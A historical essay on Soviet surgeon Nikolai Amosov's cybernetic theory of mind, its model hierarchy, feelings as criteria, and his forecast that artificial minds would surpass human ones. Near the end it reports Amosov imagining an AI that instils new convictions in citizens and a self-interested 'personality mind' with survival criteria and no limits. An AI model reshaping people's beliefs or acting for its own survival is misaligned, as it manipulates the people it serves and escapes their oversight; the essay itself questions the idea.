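# Nikolai Amosov's "Algorithms of the Mind" (1979) and his model of intelligence

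## Amosov's theory of the mind before 1979

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a Soviet heart surgeon in Kyiv who also spent decades on a theory of how a mind works. His book "Algorithms of the Mind" ("Algoritmy razuma", 1979) restated the theory, which was by then about fifteen years old. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1960s. The theory's central idea is that a brain builds simplified copies of the things around it, which Amosov called models, and that thinking consists of operations on those models. This idea does not depend on living tissue, and Amosov's colleagues later built networks and robots along the same lines.

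Amosov trained as both an engineer and a doctor. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984) lists a mechanics college in Cherepovets (1932), the medical institute in Arkhangelsk (1939) and an industrial institute, which he completed by correspondence in 1940. He worked as a shift mechanic in a power station before he turned to medicine. In Kyiv he founded a heart surgery clinic and designed a heart-lung machine, which takes over a patient's circulation during an operation and needs constant regulation. From 1959 he also headed the Department of Biological Cybernetics at the city's Institute of Cybernetics, although *Амосов Микола Михайлович* (2024), from Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, gives 1960. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.

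In 1964 Amosov formulated a hypothesis about how the human brain processes information, and a year later he published it as "Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind". The department's own history, *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, stresses that he set out to simulate the brain of a human being living in society, rather than a single function such as memory, perception or learning. He had to include fear and concern for other people's opinions, which a model of memory alone could omit, because in his theory a person's needs and upbringing affect what that person notices and does.

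Amosov's work soon reached American readers. The Joint Publications Research Service, a US government translation office, issued a paper by Amosov and colleagues (1965), *One approach to modeling psychological functions, USSR*, in May of that year. Spartan Books in New York then published Leo Finegold's translation of the monograph as *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (Amosov, 1967).

The definitions below come from Amosov's later popular booklet, *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modeling of Complex Systems", 1968). It had 88 small pages and cost 15 kopecks.

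### Complex systems, and knowing as modelling

Amosov opens the booklet by complaining that people do not know how to control complex systems, which he gives as the one reason that illness, raising children and social relations make them unhappy. He contrasts engineers, who control a machine so fully that they can build it again from nothing, with doctors, who were still arguing over whether disease begins in the nerves, hormones, viruses or heredity.

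Amosov defined a system as a number of elements, alike or different, whose links give the whole a function. A complex system has more elements and more varied relations among them. He admitted that this boundary is conventional and proposed calling a system complex only if nobody can yet picture its exact structure. In practice that meant systems "of the living type", from the cell to society. This rule makes complexity depend on what the observer knows, so a system could in principle stop being complex once somebody understood it. What counts as an element also depends on the system being modelled. A cell is an element of the body, and a person is an element of society. The modeller treats each element as a black box, attending to its inputs and outputs.

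Physics and chemistry govern complex systems, but Amosov thought they explain too little of what these systems do. His example is a spoken order, which can set off a long series of muscular actions, even the listener's self-destruction. The effect depends on the sequence of vibrations in the air and hardly at all on their energy. He concluded that information processing determines the behaviour of complex systems more than the conversion of matter and energy does. In principle, then, one could keep a system's programme (the ordered sequence of changes built into its structure) and replace the physical processes that carry it out. His later forecast that artificial minds would surpass human ones depends on this premise.

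A model is a system with its own structure and function, which reflect those of an original. It always simplifies the original and usually distorts it. A photograph is a model, and so is an electrocardiogram, which reflects a single function of the heart, its changing electrical potential. In the brain, models are groups of neurons with well-worn links between them. Amosov defined information as knowledge about a system in the form of a model, from which it follows almost automatically that "knowing is modelling". When I know something, he wrote, my cortex contains models that reflect the object. A surgeon who knows the heart has a simplified model of it in the cortex, and can "read it out" in speech, in a drawing or in the movements of an operation.

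Amosov explained ignorance by the limits of modelling. The accuracy of a model depends on how the capacity of the modelling system compares with the complexity of the object, and a brain has a limited number of elements. So a person models a few levels of a thing and leaves out the levels above and below. This sometimes does little harm. A doctor studying the effects of a faulty heart valve can ignore the molecular structure of the cells. But a doctor studying cancer who begins with whole organs will make no progress, because the fault lies in the programmes by which cells multiply. Statistical correction factors can make up for some omissions. Where they fail, the modeller has to study a lower level. Amosov thought that students of society, for example, would sometimes have to study psychology. He concluded that some complex phenomena have no simple explanation.

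He also used the thesis to explain why biology, psychology and sociology had so many theories that nobody could reconcile. Most of their models were verbal. A verbal model works only in a reader's mind, where the reader adds their own subjectivity to the writer's, and it can't be run to see what it does. Amosov wanted "acting" models that would run on computers. For a surgeon, knowing something means being able to test actions on a model of it and correct the model from the results. One of his examples, from his own operating theatre, was a heart-lung machine that cools a patient before difficult surgery. The controller tries each step on a model of the patient, applies it to the real patient, and corrects the model from the body's response before trying the next step.

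### The hierarchy of models

Amosov arranged models in levels, or "floors". His simplest illustration is a small network with receptors labelled *a* to *h*, each either active (1) or at rest (0). Receptors *a* and *b* connect to a unit *A* on the floor above, and *d* and *f* connect to a unit *B*. *A* and *B* both connect to a single unit on the third floor. When *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* fire together, excitation spreads up the links and activates the third-floor unit, which stands for the whole picture.

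He called units of this kind "letters". Other units recognise sequences in time, which he called "words". One such unit stores three successive states of a receptor and compares them with a fixed standard, such as 101. If it fires and then the unit for 110 fires, a unit on the next floor recognises the longer word 101110. Each floor therefore covers a larger stretch of space or time than the floor below.

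Amosov made clear that real brains match patterns only approximately, so many similar patterns on a lower floor excite the same model higher up. Detail is lost on the way, and nobody can reconstruct the original scene from the top floor alone. Separate models of "quality" run in parallel and recover part of the loss, mainly by registering how strong a stimulus is and how fast it changes, much as a speaker's tone can alter the meaning of a phrase. The standards also change over time and with the state of the system, and two people can form different higher models from the same scene.

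He considered the loss necessary for a usable memory, and called this kind of processing the only possible way to know complex systems. His argument does not establish that it is the only way, because he ruled out just one alternative by showing that no memory could store everything in detail.

What a surgeon sees during an operation can illustrate these floors, though Amosov's own examples here are mostly strings of letters. The low floors hold models of a patch of red, an edge and a movement. Higher up is blood welling from a line of stitches, and above that is haemorrhage. The haemorrhage model covers countless red patches that differ in every detail, and it also includes what happens next. Amosov explained foresight as reading a familiar word from its first syllables. The opening of a known sequence excites the model of the whole, including the part that has not happened yet, so the surgeon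 expects the blood pressure to fall before it does.

### Activity, and the amplification and inhibition system

Any scene excites many models together, some for its parts, some for the whole, and others for its qualities. In Amosov's theory, the choice among them depends on activity, the degree to which a model is excited at a given moment. A strong stimulus raises a model's activity, as do past training, which makes the model easier to excite, and feelings, which in his scheme register the needs of the body. An active model passes excitation along its links to other models, including models of movements, so activity also measures how strongly a model influences behaviour.

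Amosov supposed that in animals without a cerebral cortex, strong models suppress weak ones directly. He wrote that such an animal sees everything but recognises mainly what most worries or interests it. For the cortex, which holds far more models, he postulated a special mechanism called the amplification and inhibition system (SUT, from its Russian initials). He pictured it as a central station with a branching network that at every moment strengthens the most excited model and inhibits all the others. Amosov defined attention as this process and considered it the first stage of consciousness.

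The surgeon in the earlier example is now placing a routine stitch. The model of the stitch is the most active one, and the system amplifies it. Models of the monitor's beeping, the assistant's hands and an aching back are also excited, but weakly. Then blood wells up. The stimulus is strong, years of training have made the haemorrhage model easy to excite, and alarm excites it further. When it becomes more active than the model of the stitch, the system amplifies it instead, and the surgeon's attention shifts to the bleeding without a separate decision to shift it.

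The suppressed models keep gathering information about secondary events, inside and outside the body, in case one becomes important. Amosov identified this activity with the subconscious. He warned against looking for the subconscious in a particular region of the brain, because it is a way of processing information on inhibited models. If the surgeon suddenly notices that the monitor's rhythm has changed, a weakly active model was tracking it all along.

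In the booklet, Amosov reasoned that a cortex full of competing models could not produce purposeful action without order, and so he supposed a mechanism that imposes it. He offered no brain recordings or anatomical evidence. His argument makes it likely that something selects among the models, but it gives little reason to believe in a central mechanism, since on his own account simpler animals manage with strong models suppressing weak ones. He would presumably have replied that the human cortex holds too many models for that to be enough. That may be true, but he gave no calculation to show where direct suppression would fail.

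### The social human being

The newer parts of the human cortex learn easily, and Amosov held that persistent upbringing can make cortical models strong enough to overpower instinct. People then do what society requires, even when it is useless or harmful to them as organisms, and they acquire matching feelings, such as a sense of duty. He thought this capacity had made society possible.

Speech adds a second set of models to the images that come from the senses. At first a word is only a label for an image. Later, words can produce images of things nobody has seen, such as hell, which was Amosov's example, and these images may move people more than their own experience does.

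The cortex also holds models of other people. A person facing a choice imagines each possible action and notes how pleasant or unpleasant it would feel. The person then imagines the options from the standpoint of others, usually those closest to them, because others' imagined feelings also cause the person pleasure or discomfort. Memory stores the results, and the person takes the action with the best overall balance. Much of this can happen unconsciously. On this account, a surgeon deciding whether to continue a risky repair would consult a model of the patient's family as well as a model of the heart.

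Amosov's model therefore had many more parts than anyone had measured. He acknowledged that physiology and psychology had collected facts for years, but that most were qualitative and contradictory, and that obtaining proper numbers would mean redoing the experiments. He proposed what he called heuristic modelling, in which specialists fill in the missing quantities by judgement, run the model, compare its behaviour with the real system and adjust it. He described such a model as the modern form of a hypothesis. However, a model with so many adjustable guesses can be made to fit many different observations, and Amosov advised caution about results that rest on approximate numbers and a subjective choice of structure.

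He preferred networks of neuron-like elements for complex systems. He thought programs made of algorithmic blocks suited narrower jobs such as medical diagnosis or machine translation, although he later titled his 1979 book "Algorithms of the Mind". The booklet also proposed an "artificial intellect", a heuristic model of how the brain handles meaning, without emotions. It would lack creativity and will, but it could take over much of the work of digesting scientific literature.

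The Kyiv publisher Naukova Dumka published Amosov's "Artificial Mind" in 1969. He then wrote "Automata and Intelligent Behavior" (1973), an account of experience in simulation, with A. M. Kasatkin, L. M. Kasatkina and S. A. Talaev. He cited both works and the 1965 monograph in *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution*, a journal article he published in 1979, the same year as "Algorithms of the Mind".

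### The reception in Soviet science

Amosov's monograph appeared at a fairly good time. The CIA (1966) reported that the Communist Party's 22nd Congress had decided in 1961 to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy on management. According to another CIA report, Soviet work on artificial intelligence, including brain modelling, was classed as cybernetics. The department's name was therefore in official favour.

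Progress was harder in the sciences of the mind. Ivan Pavlov's theory of higher nervous activity, which explained behaviour through conditioned reflexes, had long dominated physiology. According to *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, the physiologist Bernstein had opened a long dispute over the foundations of that theory in the journal "Voprosy filosofii" ("Philosophical Issues"). The traditionalists had suffered a considerable but incomplete defeat, and everyone was tired. Psychologists had taken up cybernetic ideas and begun to publish studies that treated mental processes as information processing. Ideology still mattered, and bookshops shelved psychology under "The Theory of Marxism-Leninism".

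In this climate the reaction to Amosov's monograph was "weakly aggressive", according to the department's history. The monograph was not officially condemned, though it surely would have been five or ten years earlier, and the department carried on without interference. The same history says that Amosov's seat in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, "apparently" helped, because it counted as evidence that his theories were ideologically acceptable. This is an insider's account, from a department that called the monograph its bible, and it names no hostile reviewer. The seat may well have mattered, but the change in physiology and psychology could explain the mild reception without it.

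Amosov had also given the Pavlovians less to attack than they might have expected. In the 1968 booklet he kept their vocabulary of reflexes and signal systems, credited Pavlov, and redescribed the conditioned reflex as a set of new models in the cortex with new links between them.

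## Intelligence as algorithms acting on models

Amosov published his theory twice in 1979, in the book "Algorithms of the Mind" (Naukova Dumka) and in an eight-page article, "Algorithm of intellect and its evolution", in the March–April issue of the journal "Kibernetika". According to *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, the book further developed the ideas of the 1965 monograph. Near the end of his life, Amosov restated the theory in a thick popular volume, *Энциклопедия Амосова* ("Amosov's Encyclopedia", 2002), which combined edited and shortened versions of his earlier popular writings with a good deal of new material. The volume covers both the algorithm of intellect and its evolution, the two subjects in the 1979 article's title.

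The definitions and steps below come from this late restatement, which is not evidence of how Amosov worded any particular point in 1979. Some of the restatement is probably newer than the 1979 book. For instance, the restatement's passages on self-organisation rely on the chemist Ilya Prigogine, whose "Order out of Chaos" Amosov cites in a 1986 Russian edition.

### The definition

Amosov defined a mind as "an apparatus for controlling objects by criteria of optimality through actions with models". The apparatus consists of structures, such as groups of neurons or the genes in a cell, and the signals that pass between them. Criteria are measurable qualities the mind uses to decide how strongly to act on an object. In humans, Amosov identified them with feelings and convictions. The mind acts with a model by selectively raising the model's activity. Repeated use lowers the resistance of the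 links between models, so the mind changes itself as it works.

Amosov compared this definition with two others. V. A. Zvegintsev had described mind as something peculiar to living organisms, which Amosov remarked left no place for artificial intelligence. E. Hunt took the practical view that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests determine. Amosov's own definition concerns only what a system does and by what means, so anyone who thinks a mind must be conscious will find it too broad. He treated consciousness as one function among others, one that selects the most important models and tracks the self's position in space, in time and among other people.

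The algorithm of intelligence is the ordered activation of models according to programmes, each of which carries out what Amosov called a "portion of control". The smallest portion is a simple reflex. He called the larger ones functional acts, and a full functional act has eight stages: perception, recognition, evaluation, forecasting, goal-setting, planning, decision and action. The programmes are themselves models. Amosov thought that well-worn links between the large blocks, such as perception and planning, probably exist in the brain already, but that people form the great majority of their models and links during life.

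### One functional act

Suppose a woman has to cross a busy street to reach a pharmacy before it closes. This example shows how the stages fit together. It is not Amosov's, and some of the details below are inferences from his definitions.

Amosov held that the world is continuous and that a mind has to cut it into pieces to model it, using the physical edges of things or the limits of a single portion of perception. The result is a mosaic of separate models, joined by links that record where and when each piece occurred. The mosaic is detailed where the eye is directed and increasingly general elsewhere. Amosov illustrated this with a man who walks along a street looking about him and afterwards remembers one bright shop sign and one attractive figure. He remembers the rest of the walk as a generalised model of his own steps.

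Recognition connects the pieces with memory. Amosov thought that long-term memory holds "families" of models. A family for "bus" would include detailed and general models of buses, models of their qualities, the word "bus", and links to needs, actions, times and places. Exciting one member raises the background activity of the others, but fully exciting them takes a second source of activity. The sight of a bus therefore makes the model of stepping back easier to excite, and fear can then supply the remaining activity. Recognition need not be certain, and Amosov postulated a "criterion of risk", a probability at which the mind stops trying to identify something and moves on. The woman only needs to recognise a large shape as very probably a bus.

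Evaluation rates the recognised things by her needs. The bus is unpleasant, the pharmacy is pleasant, and a poster behind the bus stop is nearly neutral. Forecasting then produces models of what may happen next, such as the bus reaching the crossing in three seconds. Amosov gave such models two weights. The "coefficient of reality", between 0 and 1, expresses how closely a model is tied to what the receptors register at that moment. The "coefficient of the future" reduces the significance of future events. Low values of either weaken the motive to act, which would explain why an approaching bus alarms her more than the thought of being hit on some other day.

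The next product is a goal, which Amosov defined as a model of the object as it should be after the act, here a model of herself on the far pavement. To reach it she needs models of actions, which planning arranges in a sequence: wait for the bus, walk to the island, look again. The criterion of risk applies here too, because planning takes effort and time. The pharmacy will close while she is still planning if she demands near certainty, but she may step out in front of a car if she accepts too low a probability.

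She then decides to go if she expects going to feel better overall. Her muscles "read" the action models, in Amosov's phrase. Signals pass along the structure of each model and turn into movement, with energy from the body. Her brain receives information about her muscles from receptors in them, and about the traffic from her eyes. Amosov thought any complex system could be controlled only probabilistically, with feedback correcting the effect. When a cyclist appears from behind the bus, she stops, and the stages begin again with a new forecast.

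Many functional acts of different length and importance run at the same time. The woman is also holding a bag, thinking about a sick child and listening for her telephone. Some system of priorities must keep the most important act going until it is finished, and Amosov assigned this function to the amplification and inhibition system.

The eight stages are mostly names for jobs that a mind has to do. A programmer would expect an algorithm also to include a rule for doing each job, such as one that explains how to plan. Amosov came closest to giving such rules in his account of how activity spreads through links, the stopping point for recognition and planning, and his treatment of feelings.

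### Feelings as criteria

Amosov wrote that a mind controls objects and that feelings control the mind. For each need, he drew a curve with "pay" on the horizontal axis and feeling on the vertical. Pay is the return a person gets from the world, such as food, possessions, the respect of others or new information, measured in units that suit the need. Feeling runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and Amosov equated it with the activity of the nerve centre for that need. The level of a person's claims is the amount of pay that brings the greatest pleasure.

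A motive is the gain in feeling that a person expects from an act. If F(p) is the feeling that goes with pay p, the motive is F(expected pay) − F(present pay). (Amosov's main text measures the motive along the pay axis, but the caption to his graph uses the feeling axis, which makes better sense.) Suppose a hungry man at −6 expects a meal to bring him to +2, so his motive is 8. If his colleague has just had lunch and is at +1, the same meal would also bring the colleague to +2, a motive of only 1. Long satisfaction or deprivation shifts the whole curve, so the same meal can later produce a different feeling.

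Some criteria follow from the purpose of the particular mind. In animals these are instincts such as feeding, defence and reproduction. The builders of an artificial mind would write its criteria into the specification. Other criteria keep thought going. Amosov included curiosity, a need for freedom and a drive towards goals among these, and derived the last two from Pavlov's reflexes. People also invent criteria, such as religious beliefs, and train them until they work like inborn ones. A mind has to combine all these criteria on one scale to choose a single action. In a person this scale is the "level of mental comfort", the sum of the pleasant and unpleasant components of every feeling.

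Adding up feelings requires numbers, which Amosov tried to get through a questionnaire he printed in the newspaper "Literaturnaya Gazeta" in June 1990. More than 5,000 people replied, and he selected 500 answers as "expert", from psychologists, doctors, sociologists, philosophers and teachers. They ranked feelings by their power to motivate, in the order fear, hunger, sex, property, company, leadership, interest, freedom and play. Amosov also concluded from the survey that upbringing can change inborn needs by 25 per cent and that egoism exceeds altruism twentyfold.

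These figures average people's opinions about feelings and do not measure the activity of anyone's nerve centres. The twentyfold ratio is even less reliable than the ranking because it assumes that egoism and altruism can be measured in the same unit, and the comfort scale assumes a common unit for all of a person's needs. The ranking is also unstable, since a second list in the same book, of motives for work and for speaking out, puts freedom before interest. Amosov explained that the order changes with a person's social role, type of character and degree of satisfaction. That is plausible, but it means that no single ranking can measure human nature.

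Amosov knew that his data were thin. He wrote that he did not overrate his questionnaires, models or experts, and that the subject needed more solid work. He defended his approach as he defended heuristic modelling in general, by arguing that replacing words with numbers exposes contradictions and that the gaps show which experiments to do next. One result was a model of personality with four equations relating work, pay, fatigue and feeling. Solving them gives how much a person will work and earn, and their resulting level of comfort.

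This is a fair defence of building such models, but their scales are still not measurements. Amosov also tried the method on himself and reported that the models had not helped him to live, because his decisions came from the subconscious, almost spontaneously. The problem with the scales largely disappears in a machine, because the designer chooses them. Using feelings as criteria is therefore a sounder principle for building an artificial mind than for explaining a human one.

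### From the cell to society

Amosov divided the evolution of mind into six stages. In single-celled creatures, the mind is in the genes. In many-celled organisms, it is made of nerve cells. A collective mind begins to form in herds, and a creative mind appears in *Homo sapiens*. The fifth stage is society, with the collective mind of its citizens, and the last is technology and artificial intelligence. The material of the models changes from molecules to neurons to words, and Amosov expected electronics to come next.

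As the algorithm grows, functional acts become longer, so that an animal or a person can pursue more distant results, and they acquire more floors of generalisation. The criteria also change, from food, defence and reproduction to company and information, and eventually to the artificial needs that ideologies create. Amosov saw no break between animals and people in the basic laws of thinking, but he thought that humans have an extra floor above the "animal" cortex, with a large memory and the mechanisms of creativity.

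Speech made the greatest difference. When people simplify a model until it becomes a sign, the sign keeps its link to the original image but takes much less effort to handle. Signs made abstract ideas and counting possible. They also introduced a new criterion, truthfulness, which is how closely a person's words match the model they describe. At the higher levels of consciousness, people can follow their own thoughts as well as outside events, and Amosov traced hypotheses, science and art to this ability.

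Counting the genome as a mind makes the continuity of evolution easier to believe, but also less informative about human thought. A bacterium responds to its surroundings according to inherited programmes, and its genes can reasonably count as models in Amosov's sense, but it is hard to find goal-setting or planning in it. The algorithm it shares with a surgeon can hardly be the eight-stage one. At most it is the short sequence of a reflex, in which a signal activates a model and the model triggers an action that serves survival.

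### Can the algorithm be separated from the brain?

The evolutionary series depends on the premise that different materials can carry out the same algorithm. Amosov had already relied on this premise in *Modeling of intelligence* (1974). He expected models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence", meaning that their operations would correspond to those of a human mind whatever the models were made of. He still counted on physiologists' studies of the brain to help in building them.

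In a later argument about codes, Amosov supported the premise by pointing out that a model need not physically resemble its object. A sound recording stores changes over time as a fixed structure, and writing looks nothing like speech. He also still held his 1960s view that the functions of a living system could probably survive a change of material. The examples of recording and writing show that information can survive such a change, but not that everything relevant to a mind is information of this kind.

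A serious objection comes from Amosov's own theory. In a brain, activity trains the models and forms new connections between them, so running the programme keeps changing the brain itself, in ways that depend on the neurons. Amosov conceded that nobody can make an exact copy of a complex living system, because its development depends on its lower levels, down to the elements and their materials. He wrote that people therefore cannot reproduce their own minds so that the copy "follows in parallel" with the original.

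Amosov replied that an artificial mind need not be a copy of the brain. It would do without the brain's biological structures, and the speed of electronics could make up for the complexity of the cortex, which he put at 100 billion neurons with thousands of links each. He also wrote that it would need models that become more active with use, as neurons do, and a separate symbol for their level of activity.

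The reply answers the objection about copying. It is less convincing as a defence of "the" algorithm of intelligence, because somebody has to decide which properties of neurons belong in the specification, and Amosov had no independent way to do so. He called his account of memory a hypothesis and said that nobody had yet isolated the groups of neurons it assumes. He chose his level partly out of necessity, because he saw no hope of modelling the brain itself in the foreseeable future. He also complained that neurophysiology had offered no hypothesis to explain belief or will.

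### The theory before and after 1979

The emphasis on algorithms in the titles of 1979, including "Algorithms of the Mind", was at least five years old by then. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973) proposed models of planning, decision making, concept forming and the evaluation of situations, which cover several of the later eight stages. They called these models "psychological programs" and represented them as networks of meanings, so the department did not treat programmes as an alternative to the networks that Amosov had preferred in the 1960s. The phrase "algorithmic structure" followed in 1974.

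In his 2002 restatement of the ideas in his 1968 booklet, Amosov still held that knowing is modelling, that activity determines which models prevail, and that researchers should fill the gaps in their data with reasoned guesses. He also kept his medical example contrasting heart disease with cancer. The balance of feelings that determined an action in the booklet became the level of mental comfort.

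By 2002 Amosov had redefined a complex system as one with at least some features of life, above all the ability to maintain itself by regulation and adaptation. Unlike the 1968 definition, this one does not depend on what the observer knows. Machines can also meet it, and Amosov expected devices with such "elements of life" to appear soon.

The 1968 booklet described an artificial intellect that would work without emotions. The later definition makes criteria part of any mind, natural or artificial, so a machine needs some equivalent of feelings to have a mind.

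Amosov also modified his claim about the amplification and inhibition system, the supposed central station of the cortex. In 2002 he introduced it as a component of the department's artificial intelligence models. He described a more distributed process in the brain, in which inhibition follows excitation both in a neuron and in its neighbours, and the movement of excitation and inhibition through the cortex produces consciousness. He still wrote of a centre of consciousness and a centre of reality. But the central station had become mainly a device for building minds, which a working machine could justify without anatomical evidence.

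## Why Amosov expected artificial minds to surpass human ones

Amosov made this forecast most plainly in "Modeling of intelligence", an article whose English version is dated 1974. He wrote in its summary that people would be able to build models with the algorithmic structure of human intelligence in the "nondistant future", and that "ultimately these models will surpass human intelligence", though "ultimately" doesn't specify when. He also thought that an artificial intelligence could greatly speed up science.

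Amosov's reasoning, pieced together from "Algorithms of the Mind" and his books, has three steps: intelligence is an algorithm that works on models, people can discover that algorithm and build it in another material, and the built version will be free of some of the limits of a human brain. A faithful copy of an algorithm does what the original does, so the first two steps alone would give a machine equal to a person. Any superiority depends on the third step, and therefore on which human limits come from the brain's material rather than from the algorithm itself.

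The British mathematician Irving John Good had also argued for superhuman machines, in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Like Amosov, Good thought the builders would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. But Amosov's forecast does not rely on machines designing better machines. In his 2002 "Encyclopedia", Amosov even doubted that it would be sensible to program a machine to invent and test hypotheses, because the program would be very complex and achieve little without a human.

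### The limits of a human mind

Amosov first stressed the mind's limited capacity. In his 1968 booklet, he argued that people fail to control their bodies and societies because these systems are too complex for them to understand. He thought machines could extend this ability to understand.

Later, Amosov wrote that one person's mind is too limited to build a full model of any living system. He argued that genes restrict memory and the ability to form abstract ideas, and that nobody can hold a thought for more than a few seconds before competing models draw attention away. People also have to eat, love, defend themselves and socialize, which leaves little energy for curiosity and invention. He thought education helped less than one might hope because human biology "resists" excessive training of the brain. In his view, this was why schooling had not much increased the share of geniuses, though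 he implied that the number of psychopaths had grown.

People can overcome some of their individual limits by working together, but Amosov argued that books are a poor way to pool knowledge. To combine many books into one working model, a reader would have to turn them all into images in the cortex, and he thought nobody was brilliant enough to do that. Group leaders must also simplify their ideas for less able members. Amosov concluded that a group's best reasoning is worse than that of its cleverest members, although civilisation shows that groups achieve more overall.

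Amosov thought that computers could combine knowledge much better than people could. Suppose one physiologist studies the heart, another the kidneys and another the hormones. Each writes equations that link the inputs and outputs of their own part, using units and rules the group agreed on beforehand. A programmer then joins the equations into a model that runs without anyone having to hold all of it in mind.

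The idea of a joint model of the body is the most convincing part of Amosov's case, because it explains how a machine could contain a better model than any person has. He admitted that it had not worked in practice, because the available figures were still too contradictory and incomplete to combine. Such a model would also not yet be a mind, which by Amosov's definition needs criteria and a way of choosing actions as well.

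### Building the whole algorithm

Between 1974 and 2002 Amosov became much less hopeful about copying the human mind, and he eventually decided that nobody could build a comparable universal artificial mind, at least in the foreseeable future. He listed fourteen features it would need, including a changing hierarchy of criteria, trainable models, a subconscious, three levels of consciousness and fantasy. A programmer could write any one of these procedures separately, but combining them all seemed "completely hopeless" for the time being, because each new feature enlarges the program in proportion to the number of models.

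That reason is weaker than it sounds. If a mind has 10,000 models, the rules for training and inhibiting them each add roughly 10,000 values to update at each step. This growth is steady, and a faster computer can handle it. The links between models are harder to handle, since their number can grow much faster than the number of models. Even so, the argument is stronger against the computers and programmers of the time than against the project itself.

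Amosov's other reason was the brain's structure, which is complex at three levels: the molecular machinery of each neuron, the vast number of neurons in the cortex, and the even greater number of groups those neurons can form. He called even a single cortical neuron a mind, and said that nobody had yet made one.

When Amosov described a way to superhuman minds in 1974, he expected to copy the structure of the algorithm, and by his own premise an algorithm can run in another material. Being unable to copy the brain's structure therefore doesn't by itself rule this out. The molecules inside a neuron should matter only if the algorithm depends on them. His alarm at the number of neurons suggests that he had come to think the algorithm depends on more of the brain's detail than he first assumed.

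Amosov told readers they might have noticed that his enthusiasm for an AI that overtakes people was fading. His mood improved when he heard that the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, 30 volumes of 700 pages each, had appeared on the internet and that thousands of people were querying it. He wrote that people could perhaps reproduce a considerable part of the human mind's abilities with an effort comparable to decoding the genome. The online encyclopedia is weak evidence for this. It showed that computers could search a great deal of information in parallel, which had been one of his worries, but it did not show anything about planning or evaluation.

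Elsewhere in the same volume, Amosov still expected that a mind more powerful than the human one would eventually exist, and then told himself not to fantasise. The passages may have been written in different years, which would explain the change of tone.

### Would the machine inherit human faults?

Amosov thought a machine built on the human pattern would also have human failings. He named three main faults of minds. The first is limitedness, because a mind models only a small part of the world and often omits the most important thing. The second is subjectivity, because feelings steer every operation and the strongest feeling of the moment often dominates. Anger, for example, can distort any stage of a functional act. The third is a tendency to get carried away. Use strengthens a model, so a thought that arouses strong feeling returns more easily and grows stronger, and a person can become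 fixed on a false idea.

Amosov held that an artificial mind would need criteria, which bring some subjectivity, and models that strengthen with use, which can lead to fixations. It would also need belief, by which he meant a mechanism for treating an incomplete model as if it were complete. He argued that most actions on complex systems would be impossible without belief.

These faults therefore belong largely to the algorithm, and a change of material will not remove them. This complicates the 1974 forecast that machines sharing the structure of human intelligence would surpass it, because a closer copy will have more human faults. Such a machine could still be larger than a human mind. Amosov measured the "power" of a mind partly by how many models it uses and how many levels of generalisation it has, and on that measure a large enough copy would surpass people even with the same faults.

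Amosov called control reasonable when its results satisfy the criteria, which vary from mind to mind. He drew the odd but consistent conclusion that every mind is unreasonable from the standpoint of another, even a lower one. It follows that a machine could be more powerful than any person and still act unreasonably by human standards.

Amosov distinguished a "robot mind", which works for an owner who sets its task, from a "personality mind", which has programmes for survival and self-assertion and works for itself. A robot mind does not need anger or self-interest. He thought that, for limited purposes, an artificial intelligence could be "more reasonable" than a natural one because it would reduce the natural mind's faults. The owner's choice of task and criteria could still introduce bias.

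### Surpassing people without copying them

Amosov's favourite example of a limited purpose was medicine, and his sketch of an artificial doctor leaves out most of the human mind. He proposed rewriting medical textbooks as tables that link signs to diagnoses and diagnoses to prognoses, with a probability for each link. The program uses the patient's complaint to make a short list of likely diseases. It then estimates how dangerous each one is and whether doctors can treat it, which determines how certain the diagnosis has to be. It recommends tests and revises the probabilities until they are high enough, so a patient with a cold does not need a detailed examination of every organ.

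The design keeps the functional act and the criterion of risk but has no self, fantasy or higher levels of consciousness. If it could outperform doctors, surpassing people would not require copying their minds, and the list of fourteen features would no longer be an obstacle. Amosov moved towards this view while keeping the general algorithm as his guide.

Amosov expected such a program to advise doctors rather than replace them. It could handle large amounts of information, and its designers could keep subjectivity out of the assessment. But he doubted that people would soon be able to trust a machine to treat a patient, bring up a young person or govern a state. Patients, young people and states are complex systems that keep reorganising themselves, and collecting information about them is hard to automate. He considered medicine the most promising of the three because a human body, unlike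 a pupil or a society, does not invent anything.

By late 2026 his forecast had come true for at least some kinds of diagnosis. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) presented a study published in Science on October 22. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, much as in Amosov's sketch. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80 per cent against 47. Such systems run on language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Nobody filled in Amosov's tables by hand or first worked out the algorithmic structure of human intelligence. The result supports his expectation that machines would surpass people, but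 counts against his 1974 view of how they would do so. The study tested only diagnosis in simulated patients, so it does not settle his doubts about treatment.

### Hopes and fears

In the summary of the 1974 article, Amosov mentioned only the benefit of faster science. He later hoped for much more, writing that mind would be "limitless" in a world of future artificial intelligences and might one day leave biology and perhaps the Earth behind. He also imagined an artificial intelligence that would supplement a government. It might take over many functions of the collective mind, provide for citizens' needs and instil new convictions in them to soften their biological egoism.

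Many readers would see a danger in a machine changing people's convictions. In Amosov's theory, people judge what happens to them partly by their convictions, so such a machine would also change the standard by which they judged it. Amosov presented the prospect as an improvement and did not say there who would choose the new convictions.

Amosov came closest to a warning when he discussed the control of self-organising systems such as societies. A model that controls such a system has to keep changing along with it, and he thought the relation between the two posed a difficult problem. He asked what would happen when a very powerful artificial intelligence took part in control, but moved on to another subject without answering.

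In his chapter on artificial intelligence, Amosov proposed no limits on intelligent machines. He included the personality mind among the kinds to be built, with criteria of survival borrowed from living creatures, and attached no conditions to it. He was also comfortable with machines acting on their own in an emergency. His example was a device under a patient's skin that shocks the heart when it falls into a fatal rhythm, and he expected such uses to spread.

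The danger that worried Amosov came from people. He asked whether the improvement of mind could outpace the destructive self-organisation of unreasonable human beings and their societies, and said there was no answer. In his forecasts for the next 50 to 60 years, he named population, consumption and the strain on nature as threats, and artificial intelligence as one of the expected achievements of science. He concluded that humanity would survive, but only with persistent work.

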